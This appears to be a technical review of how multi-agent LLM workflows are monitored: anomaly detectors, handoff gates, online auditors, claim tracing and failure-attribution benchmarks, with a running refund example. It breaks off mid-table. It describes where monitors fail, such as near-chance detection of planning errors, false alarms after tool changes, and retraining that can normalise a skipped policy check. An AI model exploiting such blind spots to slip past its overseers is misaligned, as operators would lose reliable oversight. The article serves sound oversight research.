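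### How much do labelled failures help?

In Naagarajan and Streif's set of 165 runs, using failure labels to weight the three signals raised the AUROC only from 0.859 to 0.862. This is weak evidence that labelled failures are hardly worth collecting, because only 21 of the runs succeeded, too few for a classifier to learn much about how success differs from failure.

*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different conclusion with far more data. Its agents solve simulated escape rooms by finding clues, working out answers, reading instruments and updating the state of a puzzle. Software generates each task together with its correct answer, so it can label every action without a human or an LLM judge. The full data set has 5,200 runs by five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. The comparison of detectors used 17,180 actions, of which 19.7% were wrong.

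| Training data | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | Gemma 4, a language model, without examples | 0.60 |
| Normal actions only | DOMINANT, which models the links between actions as a graph | 0.70 |
| 5% of the anomalies labelled | DeepSAD and G-Safeguard | 0.80 |
| All actions labelled | XGBoost | 0.88 |

Labels made a large difference here, and even a small share of them helped. The results probably differ from those of Pathak and colleagues because the labels mark different kinds of failure. A detector can learn to spot a repeated call from normal runs alone, because the call changes the shape of the run. But a wrong answer can have the same format and length as a right one, so the detector needs labeled examples to learn the difference.

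These scores are for single actions, so they can't be compared directly with the scores for whole runs. The supervised scores could also be higher than the classifier would get on new tasks. If actions from the same room were in both training and test data, the classifier may have learned something about the room as well as about errors.

Detectors had the most trouble with planning errors, where the agent chose to solve the puzzles in the wrong order. The average AUROC for these was 0.51, close to chance. In a chain of errors, the first was slightly harder to catch than an isolated error of the same kind, while those in the middle were easier. A monitor may therefore raise an alert only after later steps have used the first wrong result.

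### What happens when normal changes?

A learned monitor compares new runs with those it was trained on, but the workflow and its surroundings can change after training. Solomon and colleagues tested two changes to a travel-planning application. Rewording one agent's description raised the false alarm rate only from 25% to 27%, but giving the agents a new weather tool raised it to 89%. The monitor still caught every bad run, but only because it flagged nearly every run.

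Retraining takes about five minutes on a graphics processor, or just over an hour without one. Collecting enough good runs of the new version takes longer, and the monitor is of little use until that is done. A developer who plans to add a tool can at least run the new version on test cases first.

Changes to the model are harder to plan for because, as *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out, a provider can update the model without changing the address that the workflow calls. The old reference may then cause many false alarms, or the monitor may raise few alarms because it no longer detects much. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending the agent after every new model version and replacing the old reference before the agent returns to work. That seems reasonable for an agent that makes payments, but few companies would suspend a low-risk assistant so often.

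Users can change too. Naagarajan and Streif tested the same agent with different simulated customers. Text embeddings had an AUROC of 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer but 0.547 when a smaller open model did. The AUROC for activations changed much less, from 0.781 to 0.810. A text-based monitor tested with simulated customers may therefore perform quite differently with real ones.

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats drift as a separate detection problem. The monitor's scores shift from one distribution to another at an unknown time, and the operator tries to detect the shift quickly without too many false alarms. In practice, a sudden rise in alarms across all kinds of task suggests that the workflow or the model has changed, while a few alarms on one kind of task are more likely to reflect real failures.

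Regularly retraining the monitor on recent runs keeps its reference up to date, but can teach it to accept new errors. If a model update makes the refund agent skip the policy check in most runs, and nobody reviews those runs before they enter the training data, the next version of the monitor will treat a run without the check as normal.

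## When should a monitor check, and how early can it raise the alarm?

Rules, judges and learned detectors can all run at different points in a workflow. In the refund workflow, a monitor could check each output at the handoff to the next step, check the result after the run ends, or follow the unfinished run and decide after every step whether to let it continue. If the first step invents an order number, a check at the first handoff can stop it before the lookup. A check at the end may find the error more easily because it has the whole record, but by then the refund has gone to the wrong customer.

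### Gates at the handoffs

Singh and Pawar compared these placements in a third experiment with their financial pipeline. They altered 346 figures in the researcher's output, as before, but used Gemini 2.5 Flash for all four agents. One version had no checks, another ran a number-matching program after the last agent, and a third ran the same program at all three handoffs. The handoff checks, called boundary gates, marked each wrong figure and passed a correction to the next agent.

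| | No check | Check at the end | Gates at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered figures that survived in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports without any altered figure | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Internal consistency of the reports (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The gates needed no model calls and added about 0.9 seconds per run. The gate after the researcher caught 75.4% of the altered figures, the gate after the analyst 51.7% and the gate after the writer 10.7%. Singh and Pawar attribute the decline to the fading of detectability described earlier. They treat each gate as an independent chance to catch an error. If s_k is the share of errors that escape gate k, the share that survives in a pipeline of n agents is

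P(survival) = s₁ × s₂ × … × s₍ₙ₋₁₎

Here that gives 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893, or about 10.6%, but the measured value was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to format changes, such as rounding or a switch from "$71.2 billion" to "71.2B", which kept the program from detecting some wrong figures.

Format changes may well have contributed, but a more basic problem is the formula's assumption that later gates catch the errors earlier gates missed at the same rate as any others. The first gate missed 85 figures. The formula predicts that the other two would catch about 48 of them, but they caught only 5. The remaining 80 figures (23.1%) passed every gate, more than twice the predicted share. The measured survival rate is lower than 23.1% only because some uncaught figures dropped out of the reports on their own, as many did in the pipeline without checks. Repeating the same check therefore adds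 little protection against the errors it tends to miss, and a different kind of check would probably help more.

The three catch rates are also easy to misread because each is a share of all 346 figures, including those that had already disappeared. Only 24.6% of the altered figures were still in the writer's output, so the last gate caught more than two-fifths of the ones that remained.

Singh and Pawar advise developers to invest in the first gate, which they consider worth more than the other two combined. Their data only partly support this. After the first gate, the analyst's output still contained 70.2% of the altered figures, compared with 92.2% in the pipeline without checks. The larger reduction came after the second gate, when the writer's output contained 24.6%, compared with 65.9% without checks. The analyst seems to have repeated many figures that the first gate had marked as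 wrong, or quoted them next to the correction.

### Does timing matter more than method?

Singh and Pawar conclude that timing matters more than method. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the end check could detect errors but not correct them in the final report, so the survival rate could hardly fall. The end-check version was in effect a second run of the pipeline without checks, and the difference between 60.7% and 58.4% is due to chance.

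The same reasoning casts doubt on whether the gates made the reports less consistent. The end check can't have caused the rise in consistency from 4.16 to 4.44, so differences of that size can arise by chance. The score with the gates was 3.93, only 0.23 below the score without checks. The score also doesn't measure whether the figures are true, so a smooth report built on a false figure scores well.

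A fairer comparison would let the end check replace wrong figures or return the report to the writer. In Singh and Pawar's first experiment, the number-matching program still recognised 67.1% of the altered figures in the reviewer's output, so an end check that could correct them might have removed many. The ratios and explanations built on those figures would have been harder to correct.

The program in the first experiment also had the data set's correct answers and supporting passages, as well as the researcher's original figures, which many deployments lack. The paper does not specify exactly what each gate compared the figures with. A real pipeline might have only the filings, and a gate that had to find the right figure in a long filing would probably miss more errors and reject more correct values, so the 16.2% is close to a best case.

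Even without this experiment, there is good reason to check early, because a gate is most useful just before a step that makes an error harder to find or undo. Singh and Pawar suggest placing gates where the outputs of parallel agents merge, and before an agent writes to long-term memory, since every later run may read what it stores. They did not test either placement. They also did not test handoffs that pass figures in labelled fields with their sources, which might prevent some of the damage without a gate.

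### Auditing an unfinished run

To build a gate, a developer has to know where the handoffs are and what a good output looks like. An agent that chooses its own steps offers neither, so a monitor may have to judge the run as it unfolds. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, call this *online auditing*. After each step k, the auditor receives the steps so far and makes one of two decisions:

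f(t₀, …, t_k) = continue, or alarm with a step (at most k) and an agent

The monitor should identify the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. An alarm right after that step would come before any later step could use the error.

To train an auditor, the team collected 2,272 runs of multi-agent systems on coding, mathematics and research tasks, of which 1,158 were good and 1,114 had failed. The team created about two-thirds of the failures by replacing one step in a good run with a faulty one and keeping the result only if the run then failed. In one coding example, the tests have just returned "all tests passed", but in the rewritten step the testing agent reports an off-by-one error that doesn't exist. Some of the planted faults are plain miscalculations rather than hallucinations.

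GPT-5.4 had to find the decisive error in each natural failure. Five calls to the model proposed candidate steps, and three more checked each candidate. The team accepted a step if at least two of the three checks confirmed that the step existed, was a real error, caused the failure and was the earliest error to do so.

The auditor, AgentForesight-7B, is a version of the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training had two stages:

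1. The model received pairs of partial runs that differed by one step. One ended just before the decisive error, where the right verdict was "continue", and the other included the error, where the right verdict was an alarm. Training made the right verdict more likely in each case.
2. The model produced eight verdicts on each partial run, and reinforcement learning favoured the best of them. A correct "continue" earned 1 point, while a false alarm or a missed error lost 1 point. A justified alarm earned up to 1 point, depending on whether it named the right agent and how close the named step k̂ was to the true step k*. The score for the step was exp(−(k̂ − k*)²/2σ²), which is 1 for an exact match and falls quickly with distance.

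The team then compared the auditor with larger models that received the same instructions but no special training. The test had 163 failed runs and 169 good ones.

| Auditor | Failed runs flagged | Failed runs where it named the right step | Good runs flagged | Seconds per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight-7B | 77% | 60% | 2.4% | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 87% | 54% | 43% | 25.8 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 86% | 38% | 68% | 12.1 |
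| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88% | 33% | 69% | 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88% | 38% | 86% | 3.6 |

The first column of percentages is calculated from the paper's other scores. The larger models flagged more failures but also far more good runs, so the training mainly taught the small model when not to raise an alarm. Speed also matters if the workflow has to wait for each verdict. For an average run of 11.5 steps, the checks would take about 12 seconds with AgentForesight-7B and five minutes with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

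### How far to trust the low false alarm rate

The successful runs in this test were unusually clean because Zhang and colleagues removed any that had a tool error, an empty prediction, or a step that an LLM judge found inconsistent with the agent's stated goal. This filtering makes sense for training, but ordinary successful runs often contain errors that the agent notices and repairs. The test therefore left out most of the successful runs likely to trigger a false alarm.

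The few false alarms are further evidence of this. AgentForesight-7B raised four, three in mathematics runs where the agents were correcting their own work. In one, the right answer was 11, but a checking tool reported a mismatch between 13 and 11. The checking agent repeated this message, then reworked the algebra and confirmed 11, but the auditor had already treated the message as proof of a decisive error.

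The auditor's lead also depends on the kind of failure. On a combined score for finding the exact step, it beat DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 27 points in mathematics and 30 in coding, where most or all of the failures were artificial. On research tasks, where most failures were natural, it led by only 7 points. The auditor may have learned to recognise artificial failures partly by their style.

On Who&When, a separate collection of failed runs, AgentForesight-7B identified the right step in 57.7% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 38.1%. These percentages could be 15 out of 26 and 16 out of 42, in which case each model may have been scored only on the runs it flagged. If so, the two models located about the same number of errors, but AgentForesight-7B, the smaller model, raised fewer alarms.

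These scores compare the step the auditor identified with the labelled one, but they don't measure how early the alarm came. An auditor that correctly identified step 2 only at the end of the run would score as well as one that raised the alarm at step 2.

### Predicting how the run will end

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured timing in *Dream2Discern*. Their auditor scores each unfinished run on how likely it is to fail, rather than looking for a particular faulty step. It raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold derived from successful runs.

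Training alternates between two operations. "Dream" searches for a small change to the auditor's weights that worsens its predictions on a batch of partial runs. "Discern" then trains the auditor to predict the outcomes correctly despite that change. This is meant to create difficult examples without collecting and labeling more runs. The finished auditor does not use these changes.

The test used the same 332 runs as AgentForesight, but the auditors never received the final step. A run counted as flagged if the auditor raised an alarm at any earlier point.

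| Auditor | AUROC | Runs classified correctly | Good runs flagged when catching 95% of failures | Time-weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream2Discern (Qwen3-8B) | 0.958 | 91.5% | 32% | 73.5% |
| AgentForesight-7B | 0.838 | 77.1% | 90% | 59.3% |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 0.736 | 68.7% | 100% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.505 | 45.5% | 99% | 37.5% |

Time-weighted accuracy is the average of two numbers. The first is the share of good runs that the auditor never flagged. The second is the average share of a failed run that remained when the auditor raised the alarm, counting missed failures as zero. Dream2Discern's accuracy and time-weighted accuracy together imply that this second number was between 47% and 64%, or roughly half of a failed run.

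The comparison probably understates AgentForesight-7B's accuracy. Its results in the earlier paper imply that it classified 87% of the runs correctly, compared with 77% here. The new test withheld the final step of each run and gave the model at most 2,048 tokens, although it had been trained on up to 8,192. Dream2Discern still did better, but the real gap may be closer to 4 points than 14.

The "Dream" operation accounts for little of that gap. The Qwen3-8B auditor classified 91.6% of the runs correctly with it and 90.1% in a single training run without it, a difference of five runs. Leaving it out slightly improved the accuracy of the smaller Qwen3-4B auditor. Most of the lead over AgentForesight-7B presumably comes from training the auditor directly on how runs ended.

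An auditor like this can't distinguish an artificial failure from the good run it came from until the planted error appears, because the two runs share every earlier step. If it flags the failed run before then, it also flags the good one.

### Tracking drift and confidence

A monitor can also look for signs that an error is growing from stage to stage. Mishra (2026), in *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG*, does this for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model searches for documents and bases its answer on them. The pipeline has five stages: forming a query, retrieving documents, reasoning about them, using tools and writing the answer. The monitor, CHARM, calculates three signals between stages:

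- *Support*: a small language model estimates whether the retrieved evidence supports the stage's output.
- *Drift*: the monitor compares text embeddings to measure how far the meaning has moved between stages.
- *Confidence*: the monitor checks whether the model has become more confident than its earlier stages would suggest.

Each signal produces an anomaly score between 0 and 1, and CHARM halts the pipeline if

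0.4 × support anomaly + 0.4 × drift anomaly + 0.2 × confidence anomaly ≥ 0.55

Mishra tested CHARM on 1,500 runs with planted errors, using GPT-4o as the working model. The errors included a false document in place of the best search result, a misleading hint before the reasoning stage, and the removal of cautious words such as "possibly". CHARM caught 89.4% of the errors within one stage of their introduction and flagged 5.3% of clean runs. (Mishra gives the number of clean runs as 500, but the four sets listed add up to 600.) CHARM added about 0.2 seconds per stage. SelfCheckGPT, which checks only the final answer, caught 24.3% of the errors.

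That comparison has much the same flaw as Singh and Pawar's. Mishra defines the detection rate as the share of errors identified before the final output, so a method that reads only the final output would score zero. The 24.3% must have been calculated differently, and the two figures therefore don't show how much of CHARM's advantage comes from checking earlier.

The formula also prevents any single signal from triggering an alarm, because the largest weight is 0.4. A completely unsupported claim would pass if the meaning hadn't drifted and the confidence hadn't risen. Drift is a poor test for small factual errors, since an embedding model represents a sentence about order 4417 almost the same way as one about order 4471.

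The confidence signal has the opposite problem. The expected confidence starts at 0.5 and rises slowly, and the monitor reports an anomaly when the actual confidence is more than 0.15 above it. A model whose confidence stayed at 0.9 would set off this signal at all five stages, even though its confidence never rose.

CHARM did worse on natural errors than on planted ones. In a pilot with 50 naturally occurring wrong answers, it flagged 38 (76%). On inspection, 34 of those 38 contained an error that had spread from stage to stage. In the 12 runs that it missed, the error first appeared in the final answer, too late for a monitor that compares earlier stages, so a pipeline that relied on CHARM would still need a check on the final answer. Placing three misleading documents next to the correct one lowered the detection rate on one set of planted errors from 91.2% to 84.1%, and the false alarm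 rate was 7.8%.

### What an early alarm costs

An early alarm saves more work, but the monitor has less evidence for it, and the run might have repaired itself. Suppose the evidence so far gives the run a chance q of failing. Stopping it saves an amount c if it would have failed, and loses an amount v if it would have succeeded. On average, stopping is worthwhile if

q × c > (1 − q) × v, or q > v / (v + c)

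If a research agent has $0.50 of computing left to spend on a report worth $5 when finished, the monitor should stop the run only if it is more than 91% likely to fail. If a refund agent is about to send a customer $60 and a needless review costs $2 of staff time, a 4% chance of error is enough to justify a pause. The best threshold therefore changes during a run, rising as the remaining work shrinks and dropping sharply before an irreversible action.

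*BAGEN* (2026), a study of whether agents can judge their own budgets, tested a simple rule that ended a run as soon as the agent predicted that it couldn't finish. The rule saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 saved the most, but 6.6% of its stops ended runs that would have succeeded. Claude Opus saved 28%, and 2.2% of its stops were wrong in this way. Whether the rule is worth using depends on how much a lost success matters compared with the tokens saved.

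Interrupting a run can also do harm without ending it. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) compares pairs of runs that start from identical conditions, one with interventions and one without. In one set of tasks, only the run with interventions succeeded in 7 pairs, and only the run without them succeeded in 11. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between attempts. But the monitor intervened at least three times in 78% of the tasks, so it had many chances to disrupt a run that was going well.

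Recorded runs can't show how often an early alarm would do harm, because each shows only one way the run could have gone. In *Dream2Discern*, Zhang and colleagues changed a single action in recorded mathematics and coding runs and let the agents continue. Among the verified continuations of failed runs, 85.7% succeeded. Many of the original failures probably came from planted errors, which the new action may simply have removed or avoided. Even so, a run with a high failure score partway through can often still succeed. Neither *AgentForesight* nor *Dream2Discern* tested what happens when a live system acts on the alarms.

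Some monitors let the operator adjust the balance. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) trains a stopping rule with a setting α between 0 and 1. A higher α gives more weight to accuracy and less to speed, so the monitor tends to wait longer. The operator can change α without retraining, for example to make alarms more cautious when interruptions are disruptive. With the sequential test by Sadhuka and colleagues, the operator could choose to limit missed failures instead of false alarms.

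An operator can also use different thresholds for different responses. In the refund workflow, a weak suspicion after the order lookup might trigger only a comparison of the order number with the customer's email, which wastes very little if the suspicion is wrong. The same suspicion just before the payment call would justify holding the payment until someone reviews it.

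## Can a monitor find the step where the error began?

When a monitor holds a payment for review, the reviewer still has to find the step that caused the error. It may be the payment step itself, the policy check, or the first step, where the model extracted the order number. The operator needs to know which step it was to restart the workflow in the right place. If the model picked the wrong order in step 1 and the workflow restarts from step 3, it will propose the same wrong refund again. Restarting from the beginning every time avoids this, but it repeats correct work and may also repeat actions such as emailing the customer.

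### What makes a step decisive?

Like AgentForesight, most methods look for the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define this decisive step formally, and later work has largely adopted their definition. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run that results from replacing step t with a correct step and continuing from there. The decisive step is then

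t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

If the model picks order 4417 instead of 4471 in step 1, correcting that choice would probably lead to the right refund, so step 1 is decisive.

The definition describes an experiment, but the labels in the two main benchmarks come from people who read the logs and judged what the experiment would show. Running the experiment is also difficult because a model's output may vary between runs, so the same correction can fix one rerun but not the next.

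In Naagarajan and Streif's test, which runs without the model, a program applies the task's correct actions at each point in a failed run and checks whether the database can still reach the right final state. The decisive step is the first one after which it can't. In the refund example, this is the payment in step 3, because choosing the wrong order changes nothing in the database. Two methods can therefore give different steps and both be correct by their own definitions. Both answers are useful to an operator, who has to restart from step 1 and undo the changes from step 3 onward.

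### Tracing a claim back to its source

A monitor can locate errors more directly in workflows that write reports from documents, because each step's output should follow from its inputs. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), a Microsoft Research paper accepted for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, uses this property to trace unsupported statements backwards through a finished run.

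VeriTrail represents the run as a graph. Each node is a piece of text, which may be a source passage, an intermediate output or the final answer. An edge connects each text to every output that the model wrote from it, and each node has a stage number that reflects its place in the process. The method then works as follows:

1. A language model splits the final answer into self-contained factual claims, and VeriTrail checks each one separately.
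2. It starts with the texts that fed directly into the final answer. A model selects the sentences that strongly imply that the claim is true or false. Every sentence has an ID number, and the software discards any ID that doesn't exist, so the model can't invent evidence.
3. A model gives a verdict of "fully supported", "not fully supported" or "inconclusive".
4. VeriTrail moves back one level and repeats the check. After a "not fully supported" verdict, it looks at the inputs of all the texts it has just checked, in case it overlooked something. After any other verdict, it follows only the texts that supplied evidence.
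5. It stops when it has no earlier texts left to check, or after q verdicts of "not fully supported" in a row. The operator chooses q.

To locate the error, VeriTrail finds the last check in which the claim was supported. It attributes the error to the stage that produced the evidence for that check. If no intermediate text supported the claim, it attributes the error to the final answer.

Singh and Pawar's Boeing example can be treated as a small graph. The researcher misreported the costs in the company filings, the analyst calculated a false 8.3% rise from those figures, and the writer blamed the rise on supply chain disruptions. With q set to 1, VeriTrail should handle two claims from the report as follows.

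| Text checked | "Costs rose 8.3%" | "Supply chain disruptions raised costs" |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's calculations | Supported | Not supported, stop |
| Researcher's figures | Supported | – |
| Company filings | Not supported, stop | – |
| Stage blamed | Researcher | Final report |

The two errors sit in the same paragraph of the report but come from different steps.

Unsupported claims can also arise when a model combines weaker statements. In an example from Microsoft's *VeriTrail* blog post, the final answer says that problems with repairing electric car batteries contribute to slow car sales in China. The relevant sentences one step earlier say only that such problems "may" contribute to slow sales, and they don't mention China. A text from the step before that says battery problems influence China's electric car market, but doesn't mention slow sales. VeriTrail traces the error to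 the final answer, which seems to have merged these statements into a stronger one. A program that matches numbers would have missed this error because the claim contains no numbers.

### How well VeriTrail works, and what it costs

Metropolitansky and Larson tested the method on two collections of claims. The first has 734 claims from summaries of 22 books. A model wrote these summaries by summarising chunks and then summarising the results. The second has 560 claims from answers to 20 questions about 1,479 news articles. The answers came from GraphRAG, a system that organises documents into a network of entities before answering. The news graphs had more than 114,000 nodes on average.

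The table compares VeriTrail, running on GPT-4o, with four alternatives. The retrieval method gave GPT-4o the 15 source passages most similar to the claim. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini received the sources directly, although the news articles didn't all fit into GPT-4.1 Mini's input. MiniCheck is a smaller model trained to judge whether a text supports a claim.

| Method | Unsupported claims caught, books | Precision, books | Unsupported claims caught, news | Precision, news | Cost per claim, books | Cost per claim, news |
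|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, q = 1 | 87% | 44% | 90% | 55% | $0.90 | $1.22 |
| VeriTrail, q = 3 | 71% | 76% | 56% | 85% | $1.20 | $2.12 |
| Retrieval | 70% | 40% | 58% | 66% | $0.12 | $0.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 31% | 34% | 70% | 29% | $0.38 | $3.37 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 18% | 68% | 29% | 61% | $0.06 | $0.54 |
| MiniCheck | 60% | 30% | 43% | 75% | – | – |

When a single unsupported verdict is enough to flag a claim (q = 1), VeriTrail catches nearly nine in ten unsupported claims, but about half of its flags are wrong. Requiring three unsupported verdicts in a row removes most of the false flags but also misses many real errors, especially in the news data.

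A book summary contained 33 claims on average, so checking a summary costs about $30 with GPT-4o and q at 1, while human annotation would cost about $54. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cost was $0.09 to $0.14 per claim, or about $3 per summary, and VeriTrail still beat the other methods on its two main measures.

All of these scores measure detection. The data sets have no labels for the stage where an error began, so Metropolitansky and Larson could test only whether different versions of VeriTrail traced errors to similar stages overall. They did, with an average rank correlation of about 0.67. But two versions can trace the same share of errors to each stage while disagreeing about individual claims, and both can be wrong even when they agree. VeriTrail is also likely to trace some errors to the wrong stage. With q at 1, if the model overlooks the supporting sentences in the first check, VeriTrail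 stops there and attributes the error to the final answer, even if it came from an early summary.

With that caution, the results suggest that the middle steps of these workflows are worth checking. In the book summaries, VeriTrail traced 47% of the unsupported claims it caught to the intermediate summaries, 32% to the final summary and 20% to the first summaries of the text. In the news answers, the most common source, at 41%, was the reports that GraphRAG generates about groups of related entities.

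Tracing seems to help more with locating errors than with detecting them. In a smaller test, Metropolitansky and Larson kept the tracing but replaced the model's selection of sentences with a search for similar text. This version did worse than ordinary retrieval without tracing on the books, but better on the news articles. An operator who only wants to know whether a report is faithful to its sources may therefore not need the graph.

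VeriTrail also needs every intermediate output and a set of source texts to treat as true. It checks what the final answer contains, so it can't detect that an intermediate step dropped a warning. It can examine an action, such as a refund, only through text that describes it.

### Asking a model to name the step

For workflows that act as well as write, most researchers give a language model the log of a failed run and ask where the run went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues built the first widely used test of this, Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs on general research tasks: 126 from teams of agents assembled by an algorithm, and 58 from Magentic-One, a system designed by people. Three experts spent 84 hours labeling the runs, or about 27 minutes per run, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers.

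GPT-4o's best step accuracy was 25.5% on the algorithm-generated runs and 8.8% on the hand-built system. For the 25.5% result, but not the 8.8%, GPT-4o also received the correct answer to the task, which a live monitor wouldn't have. Without the answer, its best result on the algorithm-generated runs was 16.6%.

The model generally identified the exact step most accurately when it read the log one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake. Reading the whole log at once was better for naming the responsible agent, with an accuracy of 51% to 55%, but worse for naming the step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that the two scores can differ because an agent usually acts several times in a run, so a prediction can name the right agent but the wrong step.

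An approximate location may be enough for a person who is going to read the log. On the hand-built system, GPT-4o came within five steps of the labeled error in 43% of runs when it read the whole log. Runs on that system average about 52 steps, so a random guess would come that close roughly a fifth of the time. All three reading methods that Zhang, Yin and colleagues tried almost never found the exact step in the longest runs, which had 93 to 130 steps.

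*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find the step where a hallucination began. The benchmark has 693 runs by seven kinds of agent, with an average of 7.6 steps per run, and 443 of the runs contain a hallucination. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with the standard prompt, naming the right step in 41.1% of the hallucinated runs. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 32.7% to 42.7% when it read one step at a time, but it used more than three times as many tokens.

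Five commercial models located 55% of reasoning errors on average but only 12% of tool-use errors, such as a missing call or a wrong argument. A model can spot a faulty calculation in the step that contains it, but to spot a wrong argument it has to track what earlier calls returned and changed, which transcript judges also find difficult.

AgentHallu is harder than everyday use because Liu and colleagues removed every run on which four language models had agreed completely. A model also gets credit for finding the step only if it recognises that the run contains a hallucination. But the benchmark is easier in that it leaves out runs that ended without an answer. Its labels are broader than the definition used here, since they treat any wrong final answer as a hallucination, even if the agent faithfully used false information from a user. Before discussion, the human annotators agreed on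 the step 78% of the time, so even a very good method would disagree with some labels.

### How far does guessing get?

A score of 40% means little without a baseline that ignores the content of the run. Naagarajan and Streif therefore tested rules that always name the first, middle or last step.

On SILENT-Bench, its creators' method of picking the step with the most unusual internal activations found the step where the error began in 31%, 53% and 12% of failures across three groups of runs by Llama agents. Always naming the last step was right in 67%, 88% and 96% of failures in the same groups.

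The rule does well because, in most of these failures, the agent gave up without taking any action that put the goal out of reach. The label then marks the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. In a separate set of 596 failures, replay confirmed a decisive step in only 66 (11%). On 38 failures from the earlier runs with a confirmed decisive step, the best position-only rule scored 44%, against 42% for random guessing.

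The judges also lost accuracy because they and the labels defined the error step differently. GPT-4o tended to name an early root cause, while the labels marked the late point where the agent gave up. When Naagarajan and Streif explained this convention to another judge, Mistral-Small-24B, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% in one group and from 5% to 31% in another. Its first scores probably understated how well it had interpreted many of the runs, although it still didn't beat the last-step rule.

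They propose reporting the gain over position alone:

gain = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best position-only rule

A method that picks one of these positions regardless of the run's content can't have a positive gain, except by chance. The table shows the gain for ten published results on Who&When, where the best simple rules are "always first" (15.9%) for the algorithm-generated runs and "always last" (12.1%) for the hand-built system. RAFFLES, AgenTracer, CORRECT and CHIEF are later systems for locating errors.

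| Runs | Method | Step accuracy | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm-generated | RAFFLES | 51.6% | +36 (25 to 46) |
| | AgenTracer, given the correct answer | 42.9% | +27 (16 to 37) |
| | CORRECT | 38.1% | +22 (12 to 33) |
| | AgenTracer, without the answer | 37.3% | +21 (11 to 32) |
| | Best original result | 25.4% | +10 (−1 to 19) |
| Hand-built | CHIEF | 29.3% | +17 (2 to 31) |
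| | RAFFLES | 27.6% | +16 (2 to 29) |
| | AgenTracer | 20.7% | +9 (−5 to 21) |
| | CORRECT | 17.2% | +5 (−7 to 17) |
| | Best original result | 8.6% | −3 (−14 to 7) |

Six of the ten results keep a clear advantage. RAFFLES keeps one on both kinds of run, AgenTracer and CORRECT only on the algorithm-generated runs, and CHIEF on the hand-built system's runs. The original results show no clear advantage, and the 8.6% accuracy is lower than a monitor would get by always naming the last step. Naagarajan and Streif took these accuracies from the published papers and did not rerun the systems. There are only 58 hand-built runs, so the gains on them are also very uncertain.

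The choice of simple rule also matters. A rule that always names the second step scores 26% on the algorithm-generated runs, slightly more than the best original result. RAFFLES, AgenTracer and CORRECT still score much higher.

A step's position can still be legitimate evidence. *StepFinder* (2026) deliberately includes a position bias in the score it gives each step. If errors in a workflow usually start early, a monitor should use that fact. But the pattern may hold only in the benchmark, so operators should measure the gain again on runs of their own workflow.

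Some judges still perform reasonably well after Naagarajan and Streif's correction. On written solutions to math problems, where a rule based only on a step's position does little better than chance, two fairly small models found the first wrong step in 28% to 52% of cases and beat the rule on all four problem sets. This fits the AgentHallu results, since a reader can often check a line of algebra without knowing the state of a database.

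### When no single step is to blame

An agent that stops too soon may never have taken a wrong action. If the refund agent looks up the order, approves the refund and then hands the customer to a human without paying, every recorded step may be correct, and the missing payment has no step number. Labeling the error at the end of the run is a reasonable convention, and the operator can probably resume from that point because the goal is still achievable.

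The share of failures in which replay confirms a decisive step depends heavily on the agent and the task. In SILENT-Bench's airline tasks, replay confirmed one in 35% of a small Llama model's failures and in none of Mistral-24B's. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the agent, the share was 87%. For a coding agent, it was 8% if the repaired program had to pass its tests, but 52% if a failed run counted whenever the reference fix could no longer be applied. It is hard to interpret a benchmark's scores without knowing this share and the rule used to calculate it.

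Other runs contain several errors, which can make the decisive one hard to identify. In TRAIL, a collection of 143 agent runs with errors marked by people, 81% of runs have more than one error, and the average is four per run. When Naagarajan and Streif asked GPT-4o for the decisive step, it never named the labelled step, but it came within two steps of it in 18% of runs. Some of its answers may have pointed to a different real error.

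Errors can also combine so that no single correction is enough. Suppose the refund agent picks the wrong order in step 1 and then enters $600 instead of $60 in step 3. If only the order is corrected, the agent still pays out $600, while correcting only the amount still refunds the wrong purchase. Neither step counts as decisive if the other error stays in place. If the model instead reruns the later steps after step 1 is corrected, whether step 1 counts as decisive depends on whether the model happens to enter the wrong amount again.

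Zhang, Yin and colleagues avoid this by assuming that all steps after the correction are right as well. Taken literally, that assumption means an early, harmless slip would also qualify, because correcting it and everything after it produces a successful run. Their annotators had to use judgement and pick the most serious mistakes.

For runs like these, a monitor should return several suspect steps, with the evidence for each. VeriTrail can do this for written reports because it traces every claim separately. In the Boeing report, it would trace the false claim that costs rose to the researcher and the invented explanation to the writer. Correcting only the explanation would leave the false claim about costs in the report.

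## What should happen after the alarm?

The right response to a faulty step depends on what the run has already done. If the refund workflow has only picked the wrong order, it can pick again, but if it has already paid the wrong customer, picking again won't reverse the payment.

| Response | When it fits | Example in the refund workflow |
|---|---|---|
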